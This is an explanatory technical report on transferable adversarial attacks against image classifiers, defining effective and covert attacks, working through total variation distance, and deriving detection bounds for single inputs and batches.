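# Covert and effective adversarial attacks: formal definitions, and transfer bounds from total variation distance

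## What is a transferable adversarial attack, and why look for a theorem about it?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate, usually small change to the input of a machine-learning system that makes the system err. For example, slightly altering a photograph's pixels can make the system mislabel it, even though the photograph looks the same to a person. An attack transfers if it also works on a system other than the one the attacker built it against. Researchers have known about transfer since 2013 and have measured it many times, but proving anything about it has been harder. One attempt is a short theorem in an appendix to *TRS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021), a paper on how to train groups of classifiers that do not share their weaknesses. The theorem is about attacks that succeed often while barely changing the overall statistics of the inputs.

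### Classifiers and their errors

A classifier is a function that takes an input and outputs one label from a fixed list. A neural network classifier assigns each label a confidence, with the confidences summing to 1, and outputs the label with the highest confidence. For example, a classifier F might label photographs of pets as "cat" or "dog". Each photograph x has a true label y, the animal in the picture, regardless of what F outputs.

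How well F performs depends on which photographs it receives. Ordinary inputs and their true labels are usually assumed to come from a fixed probability distribution, which is unknown but can be sampled. Here, the inputs are the pet photographs that people actually upload. The risk of F is the probability that it mislabels a random draw, Pr(F(x) ≠ y), or one minus its accuracy. If F has a risk of 5%, it mislabels about 500 of 10,000 fresh photographs. A second classifier G, which another company trained for the same job, may also have a risk of 5%, but knowing both risks is not enough to tell whether F and G mislabel the same photographs.

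Risk is an average over ordinary inputs, so it barely limits what F does with photographs that the distribution hardly ever produces. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) compares classifiers of this kind to a Potemkin village, a facade that holds up on naturally occurring data but is visibly fake at points of low probability.

### Adversarial examples and the attack radius

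Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x that a network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest perturbation r that made the network give x + r that label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye.

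A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the max norm is the largest change to any single pixel. If every pixel of a 28-by-28 grey image changes by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the max norm is 0.1 but the Euclidean norm is 2.8. The attack radius R is the size of the largest perturbation the attacker may make, so its value means little unless the norm is known. In one demonstration on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Goodfellow and colleagues used a max-norm radius of 0.007, which corresponded to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

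The radius R is a proxy for keeping the image's correct label unchanged. It is meant to rule out an "attack" that pastes a dog over the cat, since "dog" would then be the correct label. A small R makes that unlikely for photographs, though it limits changes to pixels rather than to what the image shows.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. With two labels the distinction disappears, because each input has only one wrong label. This applies to the theorem in the appendix of *TRS*, which is about classifiers with two labels.

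### Why an attacker cares about transfer

The standard way to build an adversarial example uses the gradient of the loss. The loss measures how badly the network's scores fit the true label, and its gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each pixel changes. An attacker who has the gradient knows which way to change each pixel to increase the loss. Computing the gradient directly requires knowing the network's architecture and parameters, which researchers call white-box access. In the black-box setting, the attacker lacks that knowledge and can at best submit inputs and see the outputs.

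Submitting inputs to a model can be enough to attack it. But according to *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?*, query-based attacks often need thousands of queries for each adversarial example, so an operator can hinder them just by limiting how fast a user may send requests.

Transfer gets around this. The attacker trains or downloads a classifier F for the same task, runs a white-box attack on F, and sends the resulting images to G. F is called the surrogate and G the target. The attacker can build the attack without querying G, so G's owner sees nothing until the altered images arrive. Keeping G's parameters secret is therefore a much weaker protection than it seems.

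How much weaker depends on how often the images work on G. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives the most popular measure, the fooling rate, which is the fraction of adversarial examples succeeding against F that also succeed against G. If 900 altered photographs make F err and 360 of those also make G err, the fooling rate is 40%. Published rates probably overstate how well a real attacker would do. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* points out that experimenters commonly use classifiers trained on the same benchmark data, while a real attacker may have no access to the data behind G.

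### From measurements to a demand for proof

Szegedy and colleagues, who reported the first adversarial examples, also made the first measurements of transfer. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained two small networks of different design on one half, and a third network, with the same design as the first, on the other half. Then they distorted test images just enough that the first network misclassified all of them, and tested the other two networks on these images.

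The network with a different design but the same training data erred on 26.2% of the distorted images. The network with the same design but different data erred on 5.9%, not much above the 2.4% produced by random noise of about the same size. Enlarging the distortions from an average of 0.062 per pixel to 0.1 raised the two figures to 98% and 43%, while random noise of the larger size still caused errors on fewer than 3% of images. So the attacks did transfer, but the rate depended heavily on the size of the distortions, and a distortion just large enough to fool the surrogate may have very little effect on the target.

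The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) credits later work by Papernot and colleagues with finding transfer across quite different techniques, including logistic regression, decision trees and deep networks. Another survey, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), reports that deep networks keep some resilience to adversarial examples that come from a different technique, and that a large study found no transfer of targeted examples between network architectures. Making a second classifier repeat a chosen error is apparently much harder than making it err at all.

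The best-known early explanation, from Goodfellow and colleagues, starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Suppose there are n pixels and the weights have average magnitude m. If the attacker changes every pixel by R in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by R × m × n. Each pixel changes by only R, but the total effect grows with the number of pixels, and images have many. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them, with the gradient in place of the weights.

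Transfer then follows if different classifiers end up with similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues expected this because a learning algorithm that generalises well should arrive at roughly the same weights from different samples of the same data. To test the idea, they made adversarial digits to fool a deep network and gave them to two simpler classifiers. When the deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The corresponding figure for a radial basis function network, which is much less linear, was 54.3%. These results fit the hypothesis reasonably well, though Goodfellow and colleagues granted that it did not explain every error that transferred.

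An explanation like this gives a reason to expect transfer, but it doesn't give a rate or the conditions under which transfer must happen. Transfer does not always happen. *Adversarial Examples* mentions a counterexample by Tramèr and colleagues, which suggests that transfer may not be an inherent property of deep networks. In 2018, Demontis, Melis and colleagues still wrote in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* that the question of when and why adversarial points transfer "remains largely unanswered".

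In a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, Yang and colleagues made the question precise enough to answer with a theorem. They asked what conditions are sufficient for an attack to transfer, and what bounds can be put on the probability that it does. They thought earlier theory fell short on the bounds, because Tramèr and colleagues had guaranteed only that the probability was above zero, without saying how large it was.

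Yang and colleagues studied transfer for a practical reason. An ensemble, which combines the outputs of several classifiers, offers little protection if a single altered image defeats most of its members. A designer could use an upper bound on transfer to decide what to aim for in training, and a lower bound to recognise cases where the effort is hopeless. Their main theorems bound transfer in terms of the gradients of the two classifiers and the smoothness of their losses. These theorems led to the training method that gives the paper its name, Transferability Reduced Smooth ensembles. Yang and colleagues report that in a black-box test on MNIST with a radius of 0.4, their ensemble still labelled over 85% of attacked digits correctly, against 20.2% for the next best method.

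That training method does not use the theorem about distributions. The theorem is in an appendix, with a proof of a few lines. It does not involve gradients and is not specific to neural networks.

### The theorem in one sentence

Informally, the theorem is that if two classifiers both have low risk, any attack that barely changes the distribution of inputs and makes one classifier err with high probability also makes the other err with high probability.

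Yang and colleagues think this explains why attacks transfer in practice. The theorem assumes that both classifiers have low risk, which everyone who deploys a classifier wants. The researchers therefore call low risk "a potential liability". In the pet example, the 95% accuracy of both F and G would help an attack on one transfer to the other.

Whether the theorem supports that reading depends on details that the one-sentence version omits. "High probability" is a different number for F than for G, and if too much is lost between them, the bound is vacuous, like the statement that a probability is at least −0.1. "Barely changing the distribution" is a condition on the whole population of attacked images, and a small attack radius doesn't guarantee it, because the radius only limits the change to each image separately. The combination of hypotheses is also odd, because F errs on only 5% of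 ordinary photographs, yet the attack must make F err nearly always using photographs that are statistically almost ordinary. This raises the question of which attacks, if any, can do both.

### Terms and symbols

These questions are easy to confuse without fixed terms, and the notation in *TRS* is unreliable, so the table defines the terms and notation used in the rest of this report.

| Term | Meaning |
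|---|---|
| Attack strategy A | A rule, possibly random, that turns an input x into an attacked input A(x) |
| Surrogate F, target G | The classifier the attacker builds the attack against, and the one the attacker then tries it on |
| Risk at most ε | The classifier errs on an ordinary, unattacked input with probability at most ε |
| Attack radius R | The largest perturbation the attacker may make, in a stated norm |
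| (δ, F)-effective | A makes F output something other than the original true label with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Total variation distance | The largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event |
| ρ-covert | The distributions of attacked and ordinary inputs are within total variation distance ρ |
| Disagreement set D | The inputs on which F and G give different outputs |
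| Class-change rate κ | The probability that the attacked input truly belongs to a different class from the original |
| Vacuous bound | A bound that is true but carries no information |

The symbol most likely to confuse readers of the paper by Yang and colleagues is ε, which stands for the attack radius in their definition of an attack and for the risk in the appendix that contains the distribution theorem. A small ε therefore means a weak attacker in the first case and an accurate classifier in the second. They also use δ for both the perturbation and the probability that the attack fails, although in the main text they write that probability as α. They use "ρ-conservative" for the property labeled ρ-covert in the table. Their "empirical risk" is an average loss, not a frequency of errors, and it matters for some of the gradient theorems but not for the distribution theorem.

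## When does an attack count as effective?

Few attacks succeed on every input, so Yang and colleagues define effectiveness as a rate. Their main text has one condition for untargeted attacks and another for targeted ones. Take an input x with true label y, and let α be a failure rate between 0 and 1. An untargeted attack A is (α, F)-effective if

Pr(F(A(x)) ≠ y) ≥ 1 − α.

A targeted attack that aims for the label t is (α, F)-effective if

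Pr(F(A(x)) = t) ≥ 1 − α.

A smaller α means a more effective attack. If α is 0.1, the attack must succeed at least 90% of the time.

The appendix that contains the distribution theorem replaces these with a single condition and writes δ for the failure rate. The printed formula has a bracket in the wrong place. F takes an input and returns a label, so its bracket has to close around A(x), before the comparison with y. The intended condition is

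Pr(F(A(x)) ≠ y) ≥ 1 − δ.

This single condition is the untargeted condition with a different symbol. It also covers targeted attacks, as long as the target is never the correct label. Suppose half the photographs show dogs and half show cats, and an attack always makes F output "dog". The attack meets the targeted condition perfectly, but F's output is wrong only for the cats, so δ cannot be below 0.5 under the single condition.

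### What the probability ranges over

The probability is over a random draw of an ordinary input with its true label, and over any random choices the attack makes. An attack that always works on 90% of photographs and never on the rest therefore has the same δ as one that works on every photograph with probability 0.9. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) uses the same kind of double average for networks that face random noise. It takes the probability, over random draws of a labelled input and a perturbed version of it, that the network's output on the perturbed version differs from the label. Replacing the noise with an attack gives the success rate in the definition.

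*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that the measure most papers on defences report is also an average over the data. That measure also uses the label of the starting point, but in principle it concerns the worst perturbation within the attack radius, while (δ, F)-effectiveness concerns one particular strategy A. If A misses a perturbation that would have made F err, A fails on that input even though F is vulnerable there. So if A succeeds on 60% of inputs, F is vulnerable on at least that many and may also be vulnerable on the rest. Researchers often make the mistake of treating an attack's failure as evidence that a model is safe. Gilmer and colleagues cite three papers that together showed 18 proposed defences to be less robust than their inventors had reported.

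In the formula, y is the label of the original input x. If x shows a cat, y is "cat" whatever A does to the photograph. The definition therefore requires an original input, which some real attacks don't have. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of spammers drawing an image from scratch to get an advertisement past a filter. In that case there is no x, so there is no y to compare with the filter's output.

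The definition also does not require F to classify x correctly before the attack. The main text of *TRS* defines attacks only for inputs that F labels correctly, but the theorem applies A to a random ordinary input, which F may already mislabel. If A leaves such an input unchanged, F's output still differs from y, so the attack counts as successful. An attack that never changes any input is therefore (0.95, F)-effective against a classifier with a risk of 5%.

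### Effectiveness and transferability

Yang and colleagues exclude such cases when they define transfer. Their transferability indicator equals 1 for an input x if all of the following hold, and 0 otherwise:

- F(x) = y and G(x) = y, so both classifiers are right about the original.
- F(A(x)) ≠ y and G(A(x)) ≠ y, so both output something else after the attack.

For a targeted attack, the second condition becomes F(A(x)) = G(A(x)) = t. The transferability between F and G is the probability that the indicator equals 1 for a random input. An attack that changes nothing has a transferability of zero.

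The two measures can give quite different rates for the same attack. In this invented example, F and G each mislabel 50 of 1,000 ordinary photographs. Both are wrong about 10 of the photographs, so at least one classifier is wrong about 90.

| Before the attack | Photographs | F errs after it | G errs after it | Both err after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers right | 910 | 860 | 745 | 720 |
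| At least one wrong | 90 | 80 | 55 | 50 |
| All photographs | 1,000 | 940 | 800 | 770 |

The attack succeeds against F on 94% of photographs and against G on 80%, so it is (0.06, F)-effective and (0.2, G)-effective. Its transferability is only 72%, because the indicator leaves out the 50 photographs in the second row that both classifiers get wrong after the attack. The fooling rate, which counts only photographs that fool F, is 770 out of 940, or 82%.

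An attack's effectiveness and the models' accuracy together give a lower bound on transferability. The indicator can equal 0 only if F is wrong about the original, G is wrong about the original, the attack fails on F, or the attack fails on G. In the example, these have probabilities of 5%, 5%, 6% and 20%, which add up to 36%. The transferability is therefore at least 64%, and its actual value is 72%. Yang and colleagues use this bound in the proofs of their gradient theorems. It is also useful for the distribution theorem, which guarantees only that the attack is effective against G and may count photographs that G would have mislabelled anyway.

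Their experiments use another measure, robust accuracy, the share of the whole test set that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. For a single attack strategy, this is the failure rate that δ bounds. The black-box results are harder to compare, because Yang and colleagues made 18 attempts on each image, using three surrogate ensembles, three random starts and two loss functions, and counted a success if any attempt made the target err. An attacker who cannot query the target doesn't know which of the 18 images to send. Sending just one would work no more often than the reported rate, and probably less often.

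### Three meanings of "error"

Other researchers compare the classifier's output with something other than y. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature into three main kinds. If c(x) is the true label of x, an attack succeeds under each definition when:

- Prediction change: F(A(x)) ≠ F(x). The output differs from the output on the original.
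- Corrupted instance: F(A(x)) ≠ c(x). The output differs from the original's true label.
- Error region: F(A(x)) ≠ c(A(x)). The output is wrong for the attacked input itself.

Since y is c(x), (δ, F)-effectiveness is a corrupted-instance definition. All three definitions agree if F classifies the original instance correctly and the attack leaves the true class unchanged. Diochnos and colleagues consider both assumptions reasonable in some settings, such as images that still look the same to people, but not in general.

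Suppose a classifier tells handwritten 1s from 7s, and an attacker erases the top bar of a 7, so that any reader would now call it a 1. The table lists every pair of outputs the classifier could give for the original and altered images, and whether the attack counts as a success in each case.

| Output on the original 7 | Output on the altered image, now a 1 | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
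|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 7 | 7 | no | no | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no | yes | no |
| 1 | 7 | yes | no | yes |

In the first row, the classifier labels both images correctly, yet two of the three definitions count this as a successful attack. Diochnos and colleagues note that even a classifier that is never wrong may have high adversarial risk under those two definitions, though it has none under the third, the error-region definition.

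The last two columns are opposites in every row. This always happens when there are two labels and the true class changes, because an output that differs from the old label must match the new one. It affects what the theorem can guarantee about such attacks. Diochnos and colleagues also mention a stricter definition, by Suggala and colleagues, under which the output must differ from both c(x) and c(A(x)). With two labels, an attack that changes the true class cannot meet this definition.

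Prediction change has problems even when the true class stays the same. Wang and colleagues point out that a network that always gives the same wrong answer would count as perfectly robust. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) notes that an attack can also count as successful when it corrects a wrong prediction. Prediction change and corrupted instance can disagree only on original inputs that F mislabels, so their success rates differ by at most the risk of F. This gap is small for an accurate classifier, but it matters for the theorem because the printed proof uses prediction change instead of the condition in the definition.

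The gap between these definitions and the error region can be much larger. Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs that are strings of random bits. The true label is 1 if the bits at every position on a fixed list are 1, and 0 otherwise. A learning algorithm must infer the list from labelled strings. The researchers measured robustness as the average number of bits an attacker must flip to succeed.

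In one experiment the strings had 100 bits. When the true list had 20 or more bits, random strings almost never had the label 1, so the training data contained none. The algorithm then almost always kept its initial guess, that all 100 bits must be 1. A random string has about 50 zeros, and the attacker must flip all of them to change this classifier's output. Prediction change and corrupted instance therefore both give a robustness of about 50. Causing a real mistake is much easier, because the attacker only has to set the bits on the true list to 1. This changes the correct label to 1 while the classifier still outputs 0. If the list has 20 bits, this takes about 10 flips.

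Diochnos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the error-region definition by default, but it requires the true label of every attacked input. Wang and colleagues say that a lack of such labels usually makes this definition impossible to apply, so they choose the corrupted-instance definition. It needs only the labels that come with the test set, which is probably why Yang and colleagues also use y.

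### Estimating δ from a test set

Because the distribution of ordinary inputs is unknown, an experimenter has to estimate the probability in the definition by running the attack on a sample of test images. Suppose F errs on 940 of 1,000 attacked images. The estimated failure rate is 60/1,000, or 0.06, and its standard error is

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0075.

An approximate 95% confidence interval for the failure rate, 1.96 standard errors in each direction, runs from 0.045 to 0.075. The definition requires a success rate of at least 1 − δ, so the cautious claim is that the attack is (0.075, F)-effective. With 94 successes in 100 images, the interval would be about three times as wide.

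The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the images are independent draws from the distribution of ordinary inputs and that nobody used them to tune the attack. Running a random attack ten times on each of 100 images is no substitute for running it on 1,000 images, because repeated runs on one image are not independent evidence about the others. One run per image is usually enough. Wang and colleagues found this for random noise, where the errors in the estimates for single inputs largely cancel out over a large data set.

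The choice of images also matters, because many experiments leave out those that the classifier mislabels before the attack. Suppose F labelled all 1,000 images correctly before the attack and has a risk of 5%. The attack then succeeds on 94% of the 95% of inputs that F labels correctly, which is 89.3% of all inputs. It could succeed on anywhere from none to all of the remaining 5%, so the overall success rate could be anything from 89.3% to 94.3%. For an attack this strong, that uncertainty is larger than the sampling error.

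### Measuring transfer by loss

All of these measures count successes. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* instead defines the transferability of an attacked input as the target's loss on it. If the attack on F adds a perturbation r to x, the transferability is ℓ(x + r, y), where ℓ is the loss of G. For a small r, this is approximately

ℓ(x, y) + r · ∇ℓ(x, y).

The last term multiplies the change in each pixel by the rate at which that pixel raises G's loss, then adds up the results. Unlike a count of errors, a loss has a gradient, which lets the paper relate transfer to properties of the two classifiers' losses.

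But a higher loss does not always mean more errors. For attacks on classifiers with the labels +1 and −1, the paper uses a loss equal to −y times the classifier's score, where y is the true label and the sign of the score decides the predicted label. For example, an attack on two images with the true label +1 might lower G's score from 2 to 0.1 on the first and from 0.1 to −0.1 on the second. The loss rises by 1.9 on the first image and by only 0.2 on the second, but G misclassifies only the second. Yang and colleagues similarly object that a definition based on loss is only indirectly connected to the transfer that people observe. The experiments in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* report error rates.

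Still, the loss contains information that a success rate omits. One attack may stop as soon as F errs, while another uses the whole attack radius to make F err as confidently as possible. Both could succeed against F on 99% of images and so have the same δ. According to *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, researchers widely accept that the more confident attack is more likely to work on the target. The distribution theorem nevertheless gives both attacks the same guarantee if they also shift the input distribution by the same amount.

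## When does an attack count as covert, and what does total variation distance measure?

An attack that fools a classifier on 94% of photographs is of little use if the operator notices something wrong with the uploads. Yang and colleagues say attackers aim for inputs that are likely to occur and "do not themselves arouse suspicion", and they formalize this aim as a limit on how far the attack may shift the distribution of inputs.

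Let P be the distribution of ordinary inputs, and let Q be the distribution of attacked inputs, meaning the distribution of A(x) when x is a random draw from P. The published appendix defines the total variation distance between them (Definition 7) as

TV(P, Q) = sup |P(C) − Q(C)|, over all sets C of inputs.

Each set C is an event, such as "the photograph shows a sofa". For this event, P(C) is the share of ordinary photographs that show a sofa, and Q(C) is the share of attacked photographs that do. The symbol "sup" means the largest value that the gap between P(C) and Q(C) reaches or approaches over all events C. The distance is 0 if P and Q are the same, and 1 if some event always happens under one distribution and never under the other.

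An attack strategy A is ρ-covert if TV(P, Q) ≤ ρ, where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 (Definition 8). A smaller ρ is a stricter requirement, so an attack that is 0.05-covert is also 0.1-covert. The condition involves only the inputs, not the true labels or either classifier, so even an attack that swaps the two classes can have a distance of zero.

The first preprint calls this property "conservative" in the definition, but the proof of the next lemma calls the same attack "ρ-covert", probably a leftover from an earlier draft. The published version uses "conservative" in both places. "Covert" is more descriptive, since the property is about being hard to notice.

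### A distance worked out by hand

Suppose users only upload four photographs, a, b, c and d, with the probabilities in the table. The attack replaces a with b, b with c, c with d, and d with a.

| Photograph | Ordinary probability P | Attacked probability Q | Q − P | Smaller of P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.1 | 0.3 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 | 0.2 |
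| d | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

Applying the definition directly means comparing P and Q on every event. The event "a or b" has probability 0.7 before the attack and 0.5 after it, a gap of 0.2. The event "a" has probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, a gap of 0.3. No event has a larger gap, so the distance is 0.3.

Checking every event soon becomes impractical, because the number of events doubles with each additional photograph. But the distance also equals half the sum of the absolute differences, here (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.3. To see why, let C be the set of all photographs that the attack makes more likely. Adding a photograph that became less likely would shrink the gap, and so would removing one that became more likely, so no event has a larger gap than C. The gap on C is the sum of the increases. Both columns of probabilities add up to 1, so the total increase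 equals the total decrease, and each is half the sum of the absolute differences. For continuous distributions, an integral over densities replaces the sum.

The appendix of *TRS* misstates this formula. It gives the distance between discrete distributions as the ℓ1 distance between the two lists of probabilities, which omits the half. In the example that would be 0.6, contradicting the definition a few lines earlier. The lecture notes *Mixing Times, Strong Stationary Times, and Coupling* (Valiant and Wootters, 2025) include the half. The error doesn't affect the theorem, because its proof uses the largest gap. But anyone who measured an attack with the ℓ1 formula would get twice the correct value for ρ and conclude that the theorem guarantees less transfer than it does.

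Yang and colleagues also cite the wrong paper for the definition of the distance. They cite Chambolle's *An algorithm for total variation minimization and applications* (2004), which concerns the total variation of an image, meaning the sum of the changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels. This sum is zero for a blank image and high for a noisy one. It describes a single image, while total variation distance compares two probability distributions. Both errors appear in the preprint and in the published version.

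### Matching ordinary and attacked inputs

The distance can also be expressed in terms of couplings, which makes some later calculations much easier. A coupling of P and Q is any procedure that produces a pair of inputs, the first with distribution P and the second with distribution Q. The two inputs may depend on each other in any way. The total variation distance is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the two inputs differ. *Discontinuous transition in 2D Potts* (2026), a mathematical physics paper, lists this formula in an appendix alongside the largest gap and the half-sum.

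In any coupling of P and Q, the probability of a mismatch is at least the total variation distance. If an event C is more likely under P than under Q, some pairs must have their first member in C and their second outside it. Such pairs have probability at least P(C) − Q(C), and they are all mismatches.

The last column of the table shows how to achieve the minimum. P and Q overlap by 0.7. With probability 0.7, both members of the pair are the same photograph, drawn from the overlap. With probability 0.3, the first member is a and the second is b, c or d with equal chances. The first member then has the probabilities in the column for P, the second has those in the column for Q, and the two members differ 30% of the time.

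An attack A is a coupling of the ordinary and attacked input distributions, because it pairs each ordinary input x with A(x). The total variation distance between these distributions is therefore at most the probability that A changes the input. An attacker can trivially be covert by altering only 5% of photographs, but this achieves very little, because F can then err only on the altered photographs and on those it would have mislabelled anyway.

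A (δ, F)-effective attack on a classifier with risk at most ε must alter at least 1 − δ − ε of all inputs. For δ = 0.06 and ε = 0.05, that is 89%. To be 0.05-covert as well, the attack must mostly swap photographs for one another, so that their overall distribution stays nearly the same. Such swapping is why the distance in the four-photograph example is only 0.3 even though the attack changes every upload.

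### Detecting an attack from one input

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and shows a detector an ordinary photograph for heads or an attacked one for tails. The detector has to decide which it is. Any detector amounts to a set C of photographs that it flags as attacked. It is right about an ordinary photograph with probability 1 − P(C) and about an attacked one with probability Q(C), so overall it is right with probability

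½(1 − P(C)) + ½Q(C) = ½ + ½(Q(C) − P(C)).

The last bracket is at most the total variation distance, and it reaches that value if the detector flags exactly the inputs that are more likely under Q. The best possible detector is therefore right with probability (1 + TV(P, Q))/2. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for equal priors, meaning that both possibilities are equally likely beforehand. In the four-photograph example, the best detector flags b, c and d. It correctly classifies 40% of ordinary photographs and 90% of attacked ones, an average of 65%.

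For a 0.05-covert attack, a detector's success rate is at most 52.5%, barely better than guessing. Randomizing the detector does not raise this limit, because a randomized detector's success rate is an average of the success rates of deterministic detectors.

The same calculation limits how many attacks a filter can catch. The share of attacked photographs it flags exceeds the share of ordinary ones it flags by at most ρ. If the operator tolerates false alarms on 1% of ordinary photographs, the filter catches at most 6% of photographs altered by a 0.05-covert attack. Attacks are usually rare, so most of the photographs it flags will usually be ordinary. For example, if 100 of 100,000 uploads are attacked, the filter would catch at most 6 attacks and raise 999 false alarms.

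These limits apply even to a detector that knows P and Q exactly and has unlimited computing power. A real operator has only samples of ordinary photographs and may never have seen the attack, so an attack with a large distance may still go unnoticed. A weaker definition could consider only detectors that are feasible to run. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) does this by requiring attacked inputs to pass as ordinary only for circuits up to a given size.

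The detector also receives only the incoming photograph. If it had the original for comparison, it could recognise any attack that changes a pixel, whatever the total variation distance.

### Detecting an attack from many inputs

Suppose an attacker may send more than one photograph, and the operator receives n independent photographs that are either all ordinary or all attacked and must decide which. The best success rate is again half the sum of 1 and the total variation distance, now measured between whole batches. For this calculation, let ρ be the exact distance for one photograph, not just an upper limit.

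A coupling gives an upper bound on the batch distance. We pair an ordinary photograph with an attacked one in each of the n positions, independently, so that the two are as likely as possible to match. Each pair then matches with probability 1 − ρ, and all n pairs match with probability (1 − ρ)^n. The batch distance is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ρ)^n, the probability that the two batches differ. *Computing the partition function of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is hard on average* (2018) uses the same kind of coupling but adds up the mismatch probabilities, which gives the simpler and slightly weaker bound nρ.

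For a lower bound, it is enough to describe one detector and show that it works well. Let C be the event with the largest gap, with probability p for ordinary photographs and p + ρ for attacked ones. The detector counts how many of the n photographs are in C and reports an attack if the count is above n(p + ρ/2), halfway between the two expected counts. It makes a mistake only if the count strays from its expected value by at least nρ/2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such counts, limits the probability of this to exp(−nρ²/2). The detector thus reports an attack with probability at least 1 − exp(−nρ²/2) on an attacked batch and at most exp(−nρ²/2) on an ordinary one. The difference between these is a lower bound on the batch distance:

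batch distance ≥ 1 − 2exp(−nρ²/2).

The factor of 2 is unnecessary. Avital and colleagues consider U = (P − Q)/(P + Q), evaluated at a random input from an equal mixture of P and Q. The average of |U| is ρ. They bound the overlap of the two batch distributions without constructing a detector, and find that the batch distance is at least 1 − exp(−nE[U²]/2), where E[U²] is the average of U². The average of U² is at least the square of the average of |U|, which is ρ², so the batch distance is at least 1 − exp(−nρ²/2).

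For ρ = 0.05, the bounds are as follows.

| Photographs in the batch | Lower bound from counting | Lower bound from Avital and colleagues | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | vacuous | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 100 | vacuous | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.71 | almost 1 |
| 2,400 | 0.90 | 0.95 | almost 1 |

With about 2,400 photographs, the counting detector guarantees a batch distance of at least 0.90, so the best detector is right at least 95% of the time. The sharper bound guarantees the same with about 1,850 photographs. An attack that is nearly undetectable in a single photograph is therefore easy to detect in a large batch, at least for an operator who knows what to count.

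The bounds are far apart because the batch distance depends on more than ρ. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, compares two kinds of example that show this. In one, an event never happens under one distribution and occasionally happens under the other. If, for instance, 5% of attacked photographs contain a pattern that no ordinary photograph has, a single photograph with the pattern shows that the batch was attacked. The batch distance therefore equals the upper bound, and 45 photographs are enough to reach 0.90.

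In the other kind of example, the attack slightly changes how often something common happens, say from 47.5% to 52.5% of photographs. A single photograph then gives little evidence of the attack. Kontorovich proved that the batch distance in such cases is at most ρ√n, so reaching 0.90 takes at least 324 photographs. By a normal approximation, the actual number is about 1,080. Kontorovich also showed that upper and lower bounds on the batch distance that use only the distances for single inputs must differ by a factor of order √n in the worst case.

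ρ-covertness is therefore a demanding requirement for an attacker who operates at scale. Keeping the batch distance below 0.1 for 1,000 photographs requires a single-photograph distance below about 0.0145, and only a distance below 0.0001 guarantees this for every kind of attack.

Hiding attacked photographs among ordinary ones makes detection harder. If 1% of the photographs are attacked, the distance between the mixed traffic and ordinary traffic falls to 1% of its original value, from 0.05 to 0.0005. The counting detector then needs about 24 million photographs instead of 2,400 to guarantee a distance of 0.90. If the attack leaves a pattern that never occurs in ordinary photographs, about 4,600 are enough.

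### Small perturbations that are not covert

The total variation distance can be large even when the attack radius is small. Suppose an input consists of k independent numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the attack adds 0.03 to every number.

With one number, the two bell curves almost coincide, and the distance is only 0.012. With more numbers, a detector can add them all up and divide by √k. The result has standard deviation 1 with or without the attack, but the attack raises its mean from 0 to 0.03√k. No other feature of the input helps the detector, because the attack moves the distribution only in this direction. The best detector therefore checks whether the result is above the midpoint, 0.015√k, and the distance is

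TV(P, Q) = 2Φ(0.015√k) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z.

| Input | k | Shift of the mean | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 1 | 0.03 | 0.012 |
| Colour image, 32 by 32 pixels | 3,072 | 1.66 | 0.59 |
| Colour image, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 11.64 | almost 1 |

For the larger image, the distance differs from 1 by less than one part in 100 million. The attack would be 0.05-covert on that image only if it shifted each number by at most about 0.0003 standard deviations.

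For comparison with real images, suppose one standard deviation is a quarter of the brightness range. A shift of 0.03 standard deviations is then 0.0075 of the range, close to the radius of 0.007 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on ImageNet. The covert shift would be about a fiftieth of the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image.

Tiny changes to many pixels add up, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, while the natural variation of independent pixels largely cancels out. This accumulation helps the attacker move a classifier's score, but it also helps a detector that knows the direction of the changes.

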